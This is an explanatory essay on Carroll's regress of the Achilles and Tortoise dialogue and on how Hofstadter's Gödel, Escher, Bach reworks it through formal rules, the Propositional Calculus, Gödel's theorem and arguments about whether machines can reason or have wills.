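# Hofstadter's Achilles and Tortoise dialogues and the computational reading of Carroll's regress

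## Carroll's dialogue and its place in Gödel, Escher, Bach

Carroll's regress is a puzzle about deduction, the kind of reasoning in which the truth of some statements guarantees the truth of another. Lewis Carroll (the Oxford mathematician Charles Lutwidge Dodgson, 1832–1898) set it out in a short comic dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion, and has Achilles write down one more assumption after another, without end. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, reprinted the dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a long book on logic, minds and machines. He also used the two characters in his own dialogues and returned to the puzzle several times. On a later, computational reading, the Tortoise's mistake is to treat as stored data something that has to be a running procedure.

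### The argument and the notebook

An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion, the statement it arrives at. The argument in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which the philosophical journal *Mind* printed in 1895, comes from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry. It has two premises, A and B, and a conclusion, Z:

- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
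- B: the two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

When the dialogue opens, Achilles has just won the race that the Greek philosopher Zeno had argued he could never win. In Zeno's puzzle the Tortoise has a head start, and each time Achilles reaches the place where it was, it has moved on a little, so he has infinitely many stages to complete. Achilles, now seated on the Tortoise's back, answers that the race can be won because he has won it (*solvitur ambulando*, "it is solved by walking"), and adds that the distances kept shrinking. The Tortoise offers him a different course that most people think they can finish in two or three steps, though it consists of infinitely many distances, each longer than the one before.

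The Tortoise asks Achilles to imagine two readers of Euclid who are not yet obliged to accept Z. One grants that Z would follow from A and B, but does not accept A and B. The other accepts A and B, but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Carroll calls this if-then statement a "Hypothetical". Achilles thinks both readers had better give up Euclid and take up football. The Tortoise then takes the part of the second reader and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

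Achilles does the natural thing and asks it to grant the missing hypothetical. The Tortoise is quite willing, so long as he first enters it in his notebook:

- C: if A and B are true, Z must be true.

Now, says Achilles, anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise observes that he has just uttered another hypothetical, and that a person might fail to see its truth too. Achilles calls such obtuseness "phenomenal" but concedes that it is possible, so in it goes:

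- D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

He puts his pencil away, believing the race over. The Tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles declares that Logic would take it by the throat and force it to, and the Tortoise replies that whatever Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down:

- E: if A, B, C and D are all true, Z must be true.

The narrator leaves on business at the bank. When he passes again some months later, Achilles is still writing and the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says several million more are to come.

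The first added hypothetical, H₁, is "if A and B, then Z", and each later one, Hₙ₊₁, is "if A and B and H₁ and … and Hₙ, then Z". After n rounds the Tortoise has accepted n + 2 statements, and Z is not one of them. The joke about the lengthening race-course is also exact, because every new hypothetical mentions all the earlier ones. If Achilles wrote them out in full instead of by letter, each would be about twice as long as the last. Achilles can run Zeno's track because its distances shrink fast enough to add up to a finite length, but the distances in the Tortoise's course keep growing, so their total is infinite.

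After the first exchange the Tortoise hardly denies anything. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, points out that it accepts C and makes its acceptance depend on C being added as a further premise. He also doubts that the story is a paradox in the ordinary sense. A paradox leads from acceptable premises, by acceptable steps, to an unacceptable conclusion, and nobody in the story manages to infer anything.

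### Carroll's diagnosis

Validity, unlike truth, is a property of arguments rather than of single statements. An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, so a valid argument can have false premises. Dodgson cared about the distinction between truth and validity well before 1895. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll* gives an illustration from the 1890 edition of one of his geometry books, in which a Mrs. Bond asks her ducks what sauce they would like to be eaten with. When the ducks protest that they do not want to be killed, she tells them that they are wandering from the point, a reply Dodgson calls "perfectly logical". The Tortoise rebukes Achilles in nearly the same words when Achilles starts to picture a tortoise playing football.

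Carroll's only known comments on the dialogue are in his letters to G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*. In the central sentence, which Engel quotes, Carroll wrote that the paradox depends on the fact that, in a hypothetical, the truth of the protasis (the if-part), the truth of the apodosis (the then-part) and "the validity of the sequence" are "three distinct propositions". The two football players closely match this distinction. One accepts the sequence without the protasis, the other accepts the protasis without the sequence, and neither is bound to accept the apodosis.

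The sentence also helps to explain why the notebook fills up. If the validity of the step from A and B to Z is a separate proposition, Achilles can write it down, and he does, as C. But this gives him a new argument with three premises instead of two, and the validity of that argument is another separate proposition. The same thing happens each time he adds a premise.

Logicians in Carroll's Oxford disagreed about whether a hypothetical is a proposition. From late 1892 Carroll had argued about hypotheticals with John Cook Wilson, the university's professor of logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cook Wilson held that all propositions are categorical (plain assertions, with no "if"), so hypotheticals are not propositions. On his view, the Tortoise would have had no proposition to enter in the notebook. In his letter, Carroll takes the opposite view, that hypotheticals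 are propositions.

In his letter to Stout, Carroll says that C adds something to A and B, but he stops short of explaining why adding it fails to help. Most readers have supplied the missing step, which is that whatever takes a reasoner from premises to conclusion cannot itself be another premise. Engel reports that this is the most usual moral drawn from the tale and treats it as Carroll's own. The encyclopedia likewise credits Carroll as the first to recognise that the rule permitting a conclusion cannot become a further premise without an infinite regress. The dialogue supports that claim better than the letter does, since the letter mentions three propositions but no rule.

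### Rules, strings and formal systems

A rule of inference permits a reasoner to write down a new statement when certain statements are already there. Detachment, which logicians also call *modus ponens*, lets a reasoner write down y given x and "if x then y". The name fits because, as *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) explains, the rule lets a reasoner eliminate the implication and detach its consequent, the then-part, which can afterwards stand alone. If Achilles and the Tortoise had agreed to use detachment, along with a rule for joining A and B into the single statement "A and B", they would have reached Z as soon as C was in the notebook.

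A rule and an if-then statement can look almost identical when written down, and the Tortoise exploits the resemblance. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* assigns them to different languages. "If A and B are true, Z must be true" is a sentence of the object language, the language of the argument itself. The rule of detachment belongs to the metalanguage, in which people talk about those sentences and set rules for using them. Each time Achilles appeals to the rule, the Tortoise has him write an object-language sentence in its place.

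Hofstadter works with the same distinction in a stricter setting, the formal system. A formal system consists of some starting strings, which are rows of symbols that need not mean anything, and rules of inference for producing new strings. The rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, so a person or a machine can follow them without knowing what the symbols stand for. Achilles' notebook is a system with many strings and no rules. Suppose such a system starts with the strings "x" and "if x then y". It will never contain "y", even if we add the string "if x, and if x then y, then y". Adding the rule of detachment produces "y" in a single step.

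This resolves the regress as a problem about how to set up a logic, but not everything else philosophers have found in the story, and Engel sets out several other readings. On one of them, the Tortoise fails to understand the word "if", because a person who accepts P and "if P then Q", but cannot see that Q is true, does not really know that if P then Q. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the related lesson that knowing a rule means knowing how to do something, and that no list of known facts amounts to such an ability.

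Another reading concerns justification. In 1936 W. V. Quine used Carroll's regress to argue against the idea that logical truths hold because people have adopted general conventions. He pointed out that applying a general convention to a particular case requires an inference, which relies on the very logic the convention was meant to establish.

Engel is most interested in a Tortoise who grants that the argument is valid, and even that the rules of logic have a sound justification, but still does not believe the conclusion. This Tortoise doubts whether logical reasons alone can move a mind to believe anything. Pointing out that rules differ from premises will not persuade a Tortoise who already agrees that they do.

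Moktefi and Abeles (2016) note that Carroll's puzzle drew no replies in his lifetime, in their introduction to a journal issue named after the dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. An earlier paradox, which Carroll published in *Mind* in 1894, had drawn immediate replies from serious logicians. Moktefi and Abeles add that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, and that many scholars believe Carroll had no specific purpose in writing the dialogue.

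### From Zeno to Carroll to Hofstadter

Hofstadter set out to write an essay on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. He imagined "a mere pamphlet", as quoted in The New York Review of Books, but the book runs to 777 pages. It links Gödel's theorem with the prints of M. C. Escher and the music of J. S. Bach, and also covers cell reproduction and Zen koans. Twenty chapters of exposition alternate with dialogues, most of them comic and each modelled in some way on a piece by Bach. Hofstadter explains at the end of the Introduction that this lets him present nearly every new concept twice, first as an image in a dialogue and then seriously in the chapter that follows.

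The main speakers in the dialogues are Achilles and the Tortoise. In the same section, Hofstadter explains that they came to him from Zeno by way of Carroll, and he remarks that Carroll's paradox deserves to be far better known.

Hofstadter dramatizes the first link in that descent in the "Three-Part Invention", the short dialogue before Chapter I. Achilles and the Tortoise are on a dusty runway in the hot sun when Zeno comes by and uses them to argue that motion is impossible. The title puns on Bach's fifteen three-part inventions for keyboard, since the scene has three speakers and in it Zeno invents the other two. In his overview of the book, Hofstadter says little more about the purpose of the piece than that it gives the flavour of the dialogues to come. But it also introduces readers to Zeno's regress, in which infinitely many stages seem to make a race impossible, before they meet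 Carroll's, in which infinitely many premises seem to make an inference impossible.

Carroll's dialogue appears as the "Two-Part Invention", between Chapter I, "The MU-puzzle", and Chapter II, "Meaning and Form in Mathematics". It is the only dialogue in the book that Hofstadter did not write. The position suits it because Chapter I has just introduced formal systems through a small game played with strings of letters, so the reader has some practice in telling a string from a rule, a distinction Achilles fails to make. The overview describes the dialogue's topic as the relation between reasoning, reasoning about reasoning, reasoning about that, and so on.

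Hofstadter opens Chapter II by commenting on Carroll's dialogue, which the reader has just finished. He writes that the same events happen over and over in it, each time on a higher level, and compares this with a Bach canon that rises in key with every repetition. The likeness is only partial, because Bach's canon returns to its starting key after six rises, an octave higher, while the Tortoise's series of premises never returns to its start. Hofstadter thinks a philosophical problem remains once the humor is set aside, and he calls it the problem of the book: "Do words and thoughts follow formal rules, or do they not?"

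It is much broader than Carroll's sentence to Stout, which concerns the parts of an if-then statement, but the dialogue does lead to it. If thinking consists in following formal rules, the Tortoise's demand seems to apply to thought itself, because a thinker would need something to direct the use of each rule, and if that were another rule, it would need directing too. If thinking does not consist in following rules, it is hard to say how a formal system could model it, or how a computer, which only follows rules, could think. Hofstadter leaves his answer, which depends on different levels of rules, to later chapters.

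Hofstadter returned to the puzzle repeatedly in the meantime. Under "Carroll paradox", the book's index lists versions about messages, proofs and evidence, and one in symbols. Another entry connects the paradox with an argument by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of game-playing programs, that machines have no will of their own.

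## Rules and strings in Hofstadter's formal systems

Hofstadter wrote his own version of the quarrel in "Chromatic Fantasy, And Feud", the dialogue before Chapter VII, in which the Tortoise balks at the word "and". The Tortoise tells Achilles that its shell is green, and then that its shell is not green. Achilles accuses it of contradicting itself. When pressed, he explains that a contradiction means saying something and denying it within one sentence, and the Tortoise points out that it used two. Achilles then has to combine them, so he argues that anyone who believes both sentences will surely believe one compound sentence made out of them.

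The Tortoise agrees in principle but urges caution. It points out that "Politicians lie" is true, and Achilles lets "Cast-iron sinks" pass as true too, yet "Politicians lie in cast-iron sinks" is false. Achilles protests that the Tortoise should have used "and" instead of "in", and that joining two truths with "and" is harmless because that is what "and" means. The Tortoise asks why Achilles is trying so hard to get it done if it is so harmless. It sees the trap and refuses to accept "My shell is green and my shell is not green", calling it a blatant falsehood.

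The Tortoise clearly understands "and", since it can tell that the compound sentence is false. But when it accepts two sentences, it will not go on to accept the sentence that joins them, just as Carroll's Tortoise would not go on to accept Z.

### The Propositional Calculus

In Chapter VII, Hofstadter replaces the disputed words with symbols and lays down rules for using them. The result is the Propositional Calculus, a formal system for reasoning that depends only on "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (~) and "if … then" (⊃). Letters such as P and Q stand for whole statements, and a theorem is any string that the rules produce. Four of the rules matter most here (Hofstadter writes angle brackets where this version has round ones):

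- Joining: if x and y are theorems, so is (x∧y).
- Separation: if (x∧y) is a theorem, so are x and y.
- Detachment: if x and (x⊃y) are theorems, so is y.
- The fantasy rule: if assuming x leads to y by the rules, then (x⊃y) is a theorem.

Most of the remaining rules deal with "not" and "or". The system has no starting strings, so the fantasy rule has to supply the first theorem. Suppose someone assumes (P∧Q). Separation gives P and Q, and joining them in the other order gives (Q∧P). The fantasy then ends, and the rule produces ((P∧Q)⊃(Q∧P)), a theorem whether or not P and Q are true. A reasoner may carry outside theorems into a fantasy, but may carry its contents out only through the final if-then string. Otherwise, anyone could turn any string into a theorem by assuming it.

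The fantasy rule turns a fact about what the rules can derive into a string, and detachment turns such a string back into a step in a derivation. Carroll's Tortoise allows only the first conversion, so Achilles can write hypotheticals but can never use them to derive a conclusion.

The joining rule deals with the other Tortoise, the one with the green shell. If P and ~P are both theorems, (P∧~P) is too, whatever anyone thinks of the word "and". The Tortoise has some reason to be wary of this string, because Hofstadter shows that ((P∧~P)⊃Q) is a theorem for any Q. The derivation assumes (P∧~P) and separates it into P and ~P. Inside a second fantasy, it assumes ~Q, carries in P and rewrites it as ~~P, which gives (~Q⊃~~P). Another rule allows the two halves of an if-then string to be swapped and a "not" removed from each, which turns this into (~P⊃Q), and detachment yields Q. A single contradiction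 would therefore make every string a theorem. Hofstadter remarks that people do not behave like this. A person who notices a contradiction in their own thinking usually starts to question the beliefs that led to it, rather than believing everything. The calculus captures how "and" ought to work, but it is a poor model of how people think when their beliefs contradict each other.

### Carroll's regress in symbols

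As an exercise, Hofstadter asks the reader to write out the stages of Carroll's dialogue in this notation, and he supplies the first exchange. His hint is that whatever Achilles considers a rule of inference, the Tortoise "flattens into a mere string of the system".

One way to do it is to let Cₙ stand for everything the Tortoise has granted at a given stage, joined into one string, and Hₙ for the hypothetical that leads from there to Z:

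- C₀ = (A∧B) and H₀ = (C₀⊃Z)
- Cₙ₊₁ = (Hₙ∧Cₙ) and Hₙ₊₁ = (Cₙ₊₁⊃Z)

The numbering now starts from zero, so Carroll's first hypothetical, C, is H₀ instead of H₁.

| String | Carroll's letter | Written out | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ | C | ((A∧B)⊃Z) | 9 |
| H₁ | D | ((((A∧B)⊃Z)∧(A∧B))⊃Z) | 21 |
| H₂ | E | ((((((A∧B)⊃Z)∧(A∧B))⊃Z)∧(((A∧B)⊃Z)∧(A∧B)))⊃Z) | 45 |
| H₃ | none | ((H₂∧C₂)⊃Z) in full | 93 |

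Each H string is twice as long as the one before, plus three symbols, so Hₙ has 12·2ⁿ − 3 symbols. The thousand-and-first hypothetical in Carroll's story, H₁₀₀₀, would have about 10³⁰² symbols, too many for any notebook to hold.

The string H₁ is what the Tortoise offers Achilles in place of detachment. It has the same form as ((p→q)∧p)→q, which *Logic, Language, and Calculus* discusses in connection with Carroll. That paper stresses that this is a single compound sentence, so nobody can detach q from it within the object language. Hofstadter's rules derive H₁ in seven lines, with square brackets to open and close the fantasy:

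1. [
2. (((A∧B)⊃Z)∧(A∧B)) (assumption)
3. ((A∧B)⊃Z) (separation, from line 2)
4. (A∧B) (separation, from line 2)
5. Z (detachment, from lines 3 and 4)
6. ]
7. ((((A∧B)⊃Z)∧(A∧B))⊃Z) (fantasy rule)

Line 5 is the step that the Tortoise refuses to take. The derivation of H₁, the string that was supposed to make up for the missing rule, uses that rule inside a fantasy. The Tortoise grants H₁ without deriving it.

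Every later H string has the same seven-line derivation, with longer strings in it. So H₁, H₂ and all the rest are already theorems of the Propositional Calculus, and granting them adds nothing to a system that has its rules. H₀ is not a theorem, because it is false when A and B are true and Z is false. The calculus cannot rule this case out because it treats A, B and Z as single units and ignores what they say about equal sides. Carroll's C is therefore useful to a reasoner who has the rules, and everything from D onward is redundant, while a reasoner without the rules cannot use C or anything after it.

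### Prudence, Imprudence and faith

Detachment lets Achilles conclude Z, but a doubter can still ask what justifies detachment. Hofstadter takes up this question in Chapter VII with a debate between two characters, Prudence and Imprudence. They disagree about whether anyone needs to prove that all theorems of the Propositional Calculus are true when ∧ means "and", ~ means "not", and so on.

Prudence wants a proof that the calculus contains no contradictions. Imprudence thinks this is obvious, because each rule makes a symbol act as the corresponding word should, so anyone who trusts their own thinking has to trust the theorems. Prudence cannot name a faulty rule but can imagine one person deriving x while another derives ~x. Imprudence asks why that would be a problem unless ~ means "not", and Prudence replies that the rules leave no other reading open. Imprudence answers that someone so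 certain that the rules capture the meaning of "not" should not wonder whether they also produce contradictions. Imprudence adds that any proof would involve more complicated reasoning than anything in the calculus itself, and compares Prudence to a person learning English who insists on a dictionary that defines all the simple words in terms of complicated ones.

Prudence can have a fairly short proof that the system is consistent. A tautology is a string that is true however truth and falsity are assigned to its letters. Checking the rules one by one shows that every theorem is a tautology, and x and ~x cannot both be tautologies, so they cannot both be theorems. The proof is useful because a system can look obviously right and still be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege thought his system of logic was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. But Imprudence has a point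 too. The proof has to cover derivations of every length, which takes more than propositional reasoning. It also uses detachment repeatedly, arguing that if the earlier lines are in order then so is the next one, that the earlier lines are in order, and that the next one therefore is. The proof can therefore expose a badly designed rule but cannot persuade someone who doubts detachment.

Philosophers had long accepted that attempts to justify induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, are circular. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that attempts to justify deduction face a similar problem. She also showed that circular arguments can be used to support invalid rules. Her example, which she called "modus morons", infers x from "if x then y" and y. One can defend this rule in a similar way, provided that the defence itself may use modus morons.

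Hofstadter concludes that nobody can go on defending their patterns of reasoning forever: "There comes a point where faith takes over." He compares a system of reasoning to an egg. The shell gives some protection, and a careful sender packs the egg in a box, or in several nested boxes. People still send eggs, even though they can always imagine a disaster that would break them. Similarly, one can prove that a proof is correct, and then prove that the second proof is correct, but the validity of the outermost system remains an unproved assumption.

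The boxes illustrate checking for mistakes well, since another layer usually does help there. They fit doubts about detachment less well, because anyone building another box would need detachment to build it. Looking for one box big enough to hold all the others doesn't help either. *The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems* considers this move in a related setting, where one formal system models another, and credits Carroll with explaining the resulting regress. According to the paper, an infinite regress of modelling steps remains even if we choose a single system, such as the Combinator Calculus, that can model all formal systems.

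Hofstadter's argument shows that nobody can give a final proof of their basic rules, but it leaves open whether they have some other right to use them. It therefore does not establish that they rely on "faith", which usually suggests a belief that goes beyond a person's reasons for it. Crispin Wright finds the same gap in sceptical arguments about dreams and the external world in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). If I try to test whether I am dreaming, my evidence can be no better than my grounds for thinking that I carried out the test rather than dreamed it. The sceptic concludes that I have no warrant for believing I am awake. Wright answers that the argument shows only that I cannot acquire evidence that I am awake. There may also be a kind of rational warrant that needs no evidence, which he calls entitlement. He admits that this can look like wishful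 thinking, and he expects it to answer only some sceptical arguments.

Paul Boghossian examines detachment in his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from a calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. He considers the view that he is justified only if he can know that this inference is valid. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a thinker can simply see that all inferences of this form are valid. To apply this insight, the thinker still has to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore valid. That reasoning takes the same ability that the insight was meant to justify.

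But validity alone does not justify an inference either. Someone could infer that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ from the fact that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, with n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that this inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but a person who had never heard of the proof would not be justified in making it. So Boghossian concludes that basic deductive reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that the reasoner does not first establish that the step is valid and is not at fault for taking it.

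This describes Achilles' position better than "faith" does, but it does not explain the blamelessness. Boghossian explores the idea that the meaning of a word like "if" depends on the inferences people make with it, which is close to what Imprudence says about the rules. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that justifications must end somewhere, that a basic rule of inference is a plausible place for them to end, and that thinkers cannot be required to have a non-circular justification for every rule they use. But they think we still need to explain why detachment is an acceptable place to stop when modus morons is not.

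If "faith" means believing a statement, there is a further problem, because someone can believe a principle without being able to apply it. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's imaginary conversation with a man who does not see that a particular raven must be black if all ravens are. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man answers, "Okay, yes. I believe you." He also agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is one of its instances, but he is still not sure that he has to accept that the raven is black. Carroll's argument needs a step of this kind, since A is a universal statement about equal things and Z concerns the sides of one triangle.

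Kripke first developed this difficulty, now known as the adoption problem, in 1974. It suggests that people cannot adopt certain basic rules just by accepting statements of them. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, report a surge of interest in the problem but argue that it depends on natural but resistible assumptions. Even so, the raven conversation shows that Hofstadter's "faith" would have to include a readiness to draw the conclusion, which no entry in the notebook can supply. If faith were only the belief that the outermost system is valid, the Tortoise could share it, have Achilles write it down, and carry on as before. Hofstadter's other reply to Carroll, which appeals to physical hardware, tries to end the regress in a similar way.

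### Achilles' birthday and Gödel's theorem

The Tortoise tries the same trick in "Birthday Cantatatata", the dialogue before Chapter XV. Achilles, who is wearing a large birthday button, confirms that today is his birthday. The Tortoise asks whether it would be correct to conclude from this that today is his birthday, and Achilles says yes. The Tortoise then asks whether it would be reasonable to deduce it from everything said so far, and Achilles says yes again. After several more rounds, Achilles recognises the game from their discussion of Euclid and tries to end it by answering yes to all further questions of this kind at once.

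The Tortoise names this gift Answer Schema ω, after the symbol for the first position beyond all the counting numbers. Then it asks whether Answer Schema ω allows it to conclude that today is Achilles' birthday. Achilles says yes again, and this answer is number ω + 1. He bundles the later answers together too, and then the bundles, but the Tortoise names each new bundle and asks another question. They go past ω² and ω^ω as far as a schema called ε₀, and Achilles ends up paying for dinner. In his overview of the book, Hofstadter says that Achilles' repeated failures to convince the Tortoise foreshadow the repeatability of Gödel's argument.

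Chapter XV explains what he means. Hofstadter's formal system for arithmetic, Typographical Number Theory or TNT, has a string G which means, in effect, that G is not a theorem of TNT. If TNT is consistent, G is not a theorem, so G is true. Adding G to TNT as a new axiom (a starting string) does not make the system complete, because it changes what the system can prove. Gödel's method then produces another string, G′, which means that G′ is not a theorem of TNT plus G. Adding G′ leads to G″, and so on. Even if we add all of these strings at once by a single schema, as Achilles did with his answers, the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own. Hofstadter calls this essential incompleteness, and it affects every consistent extension of TNT whose axioms and proofs can be identified by a mechanical test.

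The additions have very different effects in the two series, although the series look alike. TNT plus G proves G, which TNT cannot, and further results follow when the rules combine G with the old axioms. One of them is that TNT is consistent, which TNT itself cannot prove if it is consistent. Each system in the series is stronger than the last, and the sentence it fails to prove is different each time. The Tortoise's notebook, by contrast, always lacks the same sentence, Z. It would still lack Z if Achilles entered all of the infinitely many H strings, because nobody applies a rule to its contents.

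The rules of joining and detachment end the Tortoise's series, but no new rule of inference will end TNT's incompleteness. Gödel's argument still applies to the enlarged system if it is consistent and a machine can check its proofs.

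## Levels of rules and the hardware beneath them

Hofstadter first appeals to hardware in Chapter VI, where he asks whether a message carries its own meaning or gets it from whoever reads it. One of his examples is a message in a bottle that washes up on a beach. The finder has to realise that the bottle contains a message and recognise that the writing is in, say, Japanese, before someone who knows Japanese can read it. Hofstadter calls these layers the frame message, the outer message and the inner message.

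The sender could add a label saying "This message is in Japanese". If the label were in Japanese, it would help only people who could already read the message. An English translation would reach more people, but English speakers would still have to recognise it as English. However many labels the sender adds, the finder has to recognise at least one of them without another label's help.

### The jukebox theory of meaning

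Pressing two buttons on a jukebox plays a song that was stored in the machine, not in the buttons. Marks on paper may likewise trigger a meaning that the reader's brain supplies. The "jukebox" theory is Hofstadter's name for the view that no message has inherent meaning, because a message means nothing until some jukebox adds information to it.

If the added information is another message, a regress follows. People would need a message explaining how to understand the first one, then another explaining how to understand the explanation, and so on. Hofstadter compares this with the trap in Carroll's dialogue, which he now describes as the idea that nobody can use a rule without a further rule for using it. If both ideas were right, nobody could ever understand a message or use a rule.

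But people do both all the time. Hofstadter's explanation is that intelligence belongs to brains, which are physical objects that "run without being told how to run". Evolution shaped their structure, and the laws of physics govern what they do. Brains have built-in hardware for recognising some things as messages and starting to decode them, which is why a baby can learn a first language without instructions in another.

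Hofstadter therefore accepts that the brain works like a jukebox and adds something to every message, but he rejects the conclusion that messages have no meaning of their own. If the same button played a different song on each person's jukebox, he argues, we would have no reason to credit the button with any meaning. But human brains respond to the same message in much the same way, so it makes sense to treat the meaning as belonging to the message.

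Hofstadter's version is a regress of application, in which every use of a rule needs a further rule to direct it. Carroll's Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a hypothetical proposition for it to grant, and never asks for instructions on how to use one. Philosophers more often read Carroll's dialogue as a regress of justification, in which every step of reasoning needs a further argument to defend it.

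A regress of application would stop anyone from inferring anything, so a single actual inference refutes it, just as Achilles' win answered Zeno. A regress of justification is harder to dismiss, because people could make inferences without being justified in making them.

### Samuel, Wiener and the devil's advocate

Hofstadter returns to the regress at the start of Chapter XX, the book's last, through a dispute about computers. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations and may become dangerous by doing so. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that could beat him, replied in September.

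Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes Samuel as writing that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He granted that a program might change those rules, and even the way it changes them, but held that at every level someone has to instruct it how to proceed.

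Hofstadter thinks this argument makes the same mistake as the Tortoise's. To bring the mistake out, he plays devil's advocate and uses Carroll's regress to argue that only people can reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To use a rule, a system that depends on rules needs a metarule telling it when to apply the rule, a further rule for the metarule, and so on.
2. Such a system could therefore never take a single step of reasoning.
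3. People do take steps of reasoning, so they must be "informal systems" that operate without rules.
4. A machine cannot do anything unless a rule tells it to.
5. Machines therefore cannot reason.

Hofstadter rejects the fourth claim. Machines and people both consist of hardware that runs by itself, according to the laws of physics. The lowest-level rules are built into that hardware, and in Hofstadter's words "they run without permission".

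An AND gate, a simple electronic component, illustrates the point. Its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. The connections between its transistors make the output voltage rise, without the gate looking up a rule. This also removes the reason for thinking that people must be informal systems, since a system can depend on rules without needing a metarule for each one. Hofstadter concludes that Carroll's dialogue reveals no difference between people and machines.

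Hofstadter then makes the same reply about wanting. On his reading, Samuel thinks a machine could have desires of its own only if it had programmed itself from nothing. No person passes that test either, since people want things without having designed their brains or chosen their first desires. Hofstadter expects machines to have wills for much the same reason people do, because of how their hardware and software are organised on many levels.

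Samuel had anticipated part of this. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Hofstadter accepts that people are mechanical at the lowest level but denies that this makes their wills an illusion.

His reply does less to answer Samuel's complaint that a machine's aims belong to someone else. A programmer chooses a program's goals, whereas human desires evolved without anyone choosing them. But this difference may not matter, since parents deliberately teach their children to want certain things, and the children's wants are still their own.

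Hofstadter ends this part of the chapter with two forecasts, that reasoning can be mechanized and that the will "will be mechanized". The forecast about reasoning looks right in 2026. Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AIs outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. Hofstadter did not expect it to happen like this, and said in a 2023 interview, quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, that the speed of progress had surprised him. He is not convinced that today's chatbots have minds. In a letter reprinted by Marcus in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he finds nothing like genuine thinking in their talk about their own consciousness, though he encloses a description of what would persuade him that a computer was conscious.

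### Self-modifying chess

After discussing Samuel, Hofstadter returns to the question he asked after Carroll's dialogue, whether words and thoughts follow formal rules. He says they do, if one looks for the rules at the lowest level, the hardware. People can change how they think, and even how they make such changes, but they cannot change how their neurons work by thinking. Hofstadter adds that software can be flexible because the hardware beneath it is rigid.

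He illustrates this with a version of chess in which players can use a turn to change the rules. A knight normally moves one square in one direction and two in another. In one variant, a player may raise or lower either number by one, so the knight might move one and three, then zero and three. The game then has rules for moving pieces and metarules for changing those rules.

To add more levels, Hofstadter imagines a row of chessboards. The game is played on the first board, the position on the second encodes the rules for the first, the third encodes the rules for the second, and so on. Players can move pieces on any board except the last, because no board encodes rules for it.

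He then collapses all the boards into one. Every position is now both a state of the game and a set of rules, so each move changes the rules that determine which moves are possible. The players still have to agree how to read a position as a set of rules, and they still have to take turns. Hofstadter calls these conventions the inviolate level because they govern the game and no move can alter them. The players could let the board change these conventions too, but they would need further conventions for doing so, and those would form a new inviolate level.

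The game shows that something always stays fixed when a system changes its own rules. But the game alone does not end the regress of application, because the players' conventions are also rules, and someone could ask how the players know how to apply them. The regress ends because the players have brains. Even brains are not completely fixed, since learning changes the connections between neurons. The inviolate part is the physics, which stays the same whatever a person learns.

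This makes Hofstadter's answer to his question weaker than it sounds. The laws of physics describe everything neurons do, even when their owner reasons badly. Hofstadter makes a similar point in Chapter XVII, in a drawing captioned "The brain is rational; the mind may not be." A person can break a rule of inference but not a law of physics, so finding rules in the hardware does not show that a person's thoughts follow the rules of logic.

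### Causes and reasons

The same difference underlies an objection to Hofstadter's whole reply. Explaining what makes a brain or a machine take a step does not show whether the step is a good one. Suppose engineers build one circuit that performs detachment and another that performs Haack's invalid rule, "modus morons". Neither circuit needs permission to run, and physics explains both equally well. If the Tortoise asks why it should trust the first circuit and not the second, pointing to the hardware will not answer the question.

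Hofstadter's wording hides this difficulty. In Chapter XX, he summarises the Tortoise's position as a demand for higher-level rules to *justify* each step. The devil's advocate then talks about metarules that determine *when* a machine applies its rules, and the appeal to hardware answers only this question of when to apply them.

The simplest defence of Hofstadter is that he does not need to justify detachment here. He wants to know whether machines can reason, and the devil's advocate says that the regress would stop them from even starting. If it does not, the argument fails, even if no one can justify detachment. Elsewhere, in the debate between Prudence and Imprudence, Hofstadter says that justification has to end in faith.

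A bolder defence is that reliable hardware is enough for justification. On this view, a reasoner is entitled to a conclusion if it comes from a process that does not lead from truths to falsehoods, even if the reasoner cannot show that the process has this property. Evolution might help explain why human brains have such processes, since animals that drew disastrous conclusions would have left fewer descendants.

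But Boghossian's example of a person who happens to infer Fermat's last theorem counts against the simple form of this view, because that inference is perfectly reliable but unjustified. The appeal to hardware fits better with his idea that basic reasoning is "blind but blameless", though it explains only why the reasoning is blind.

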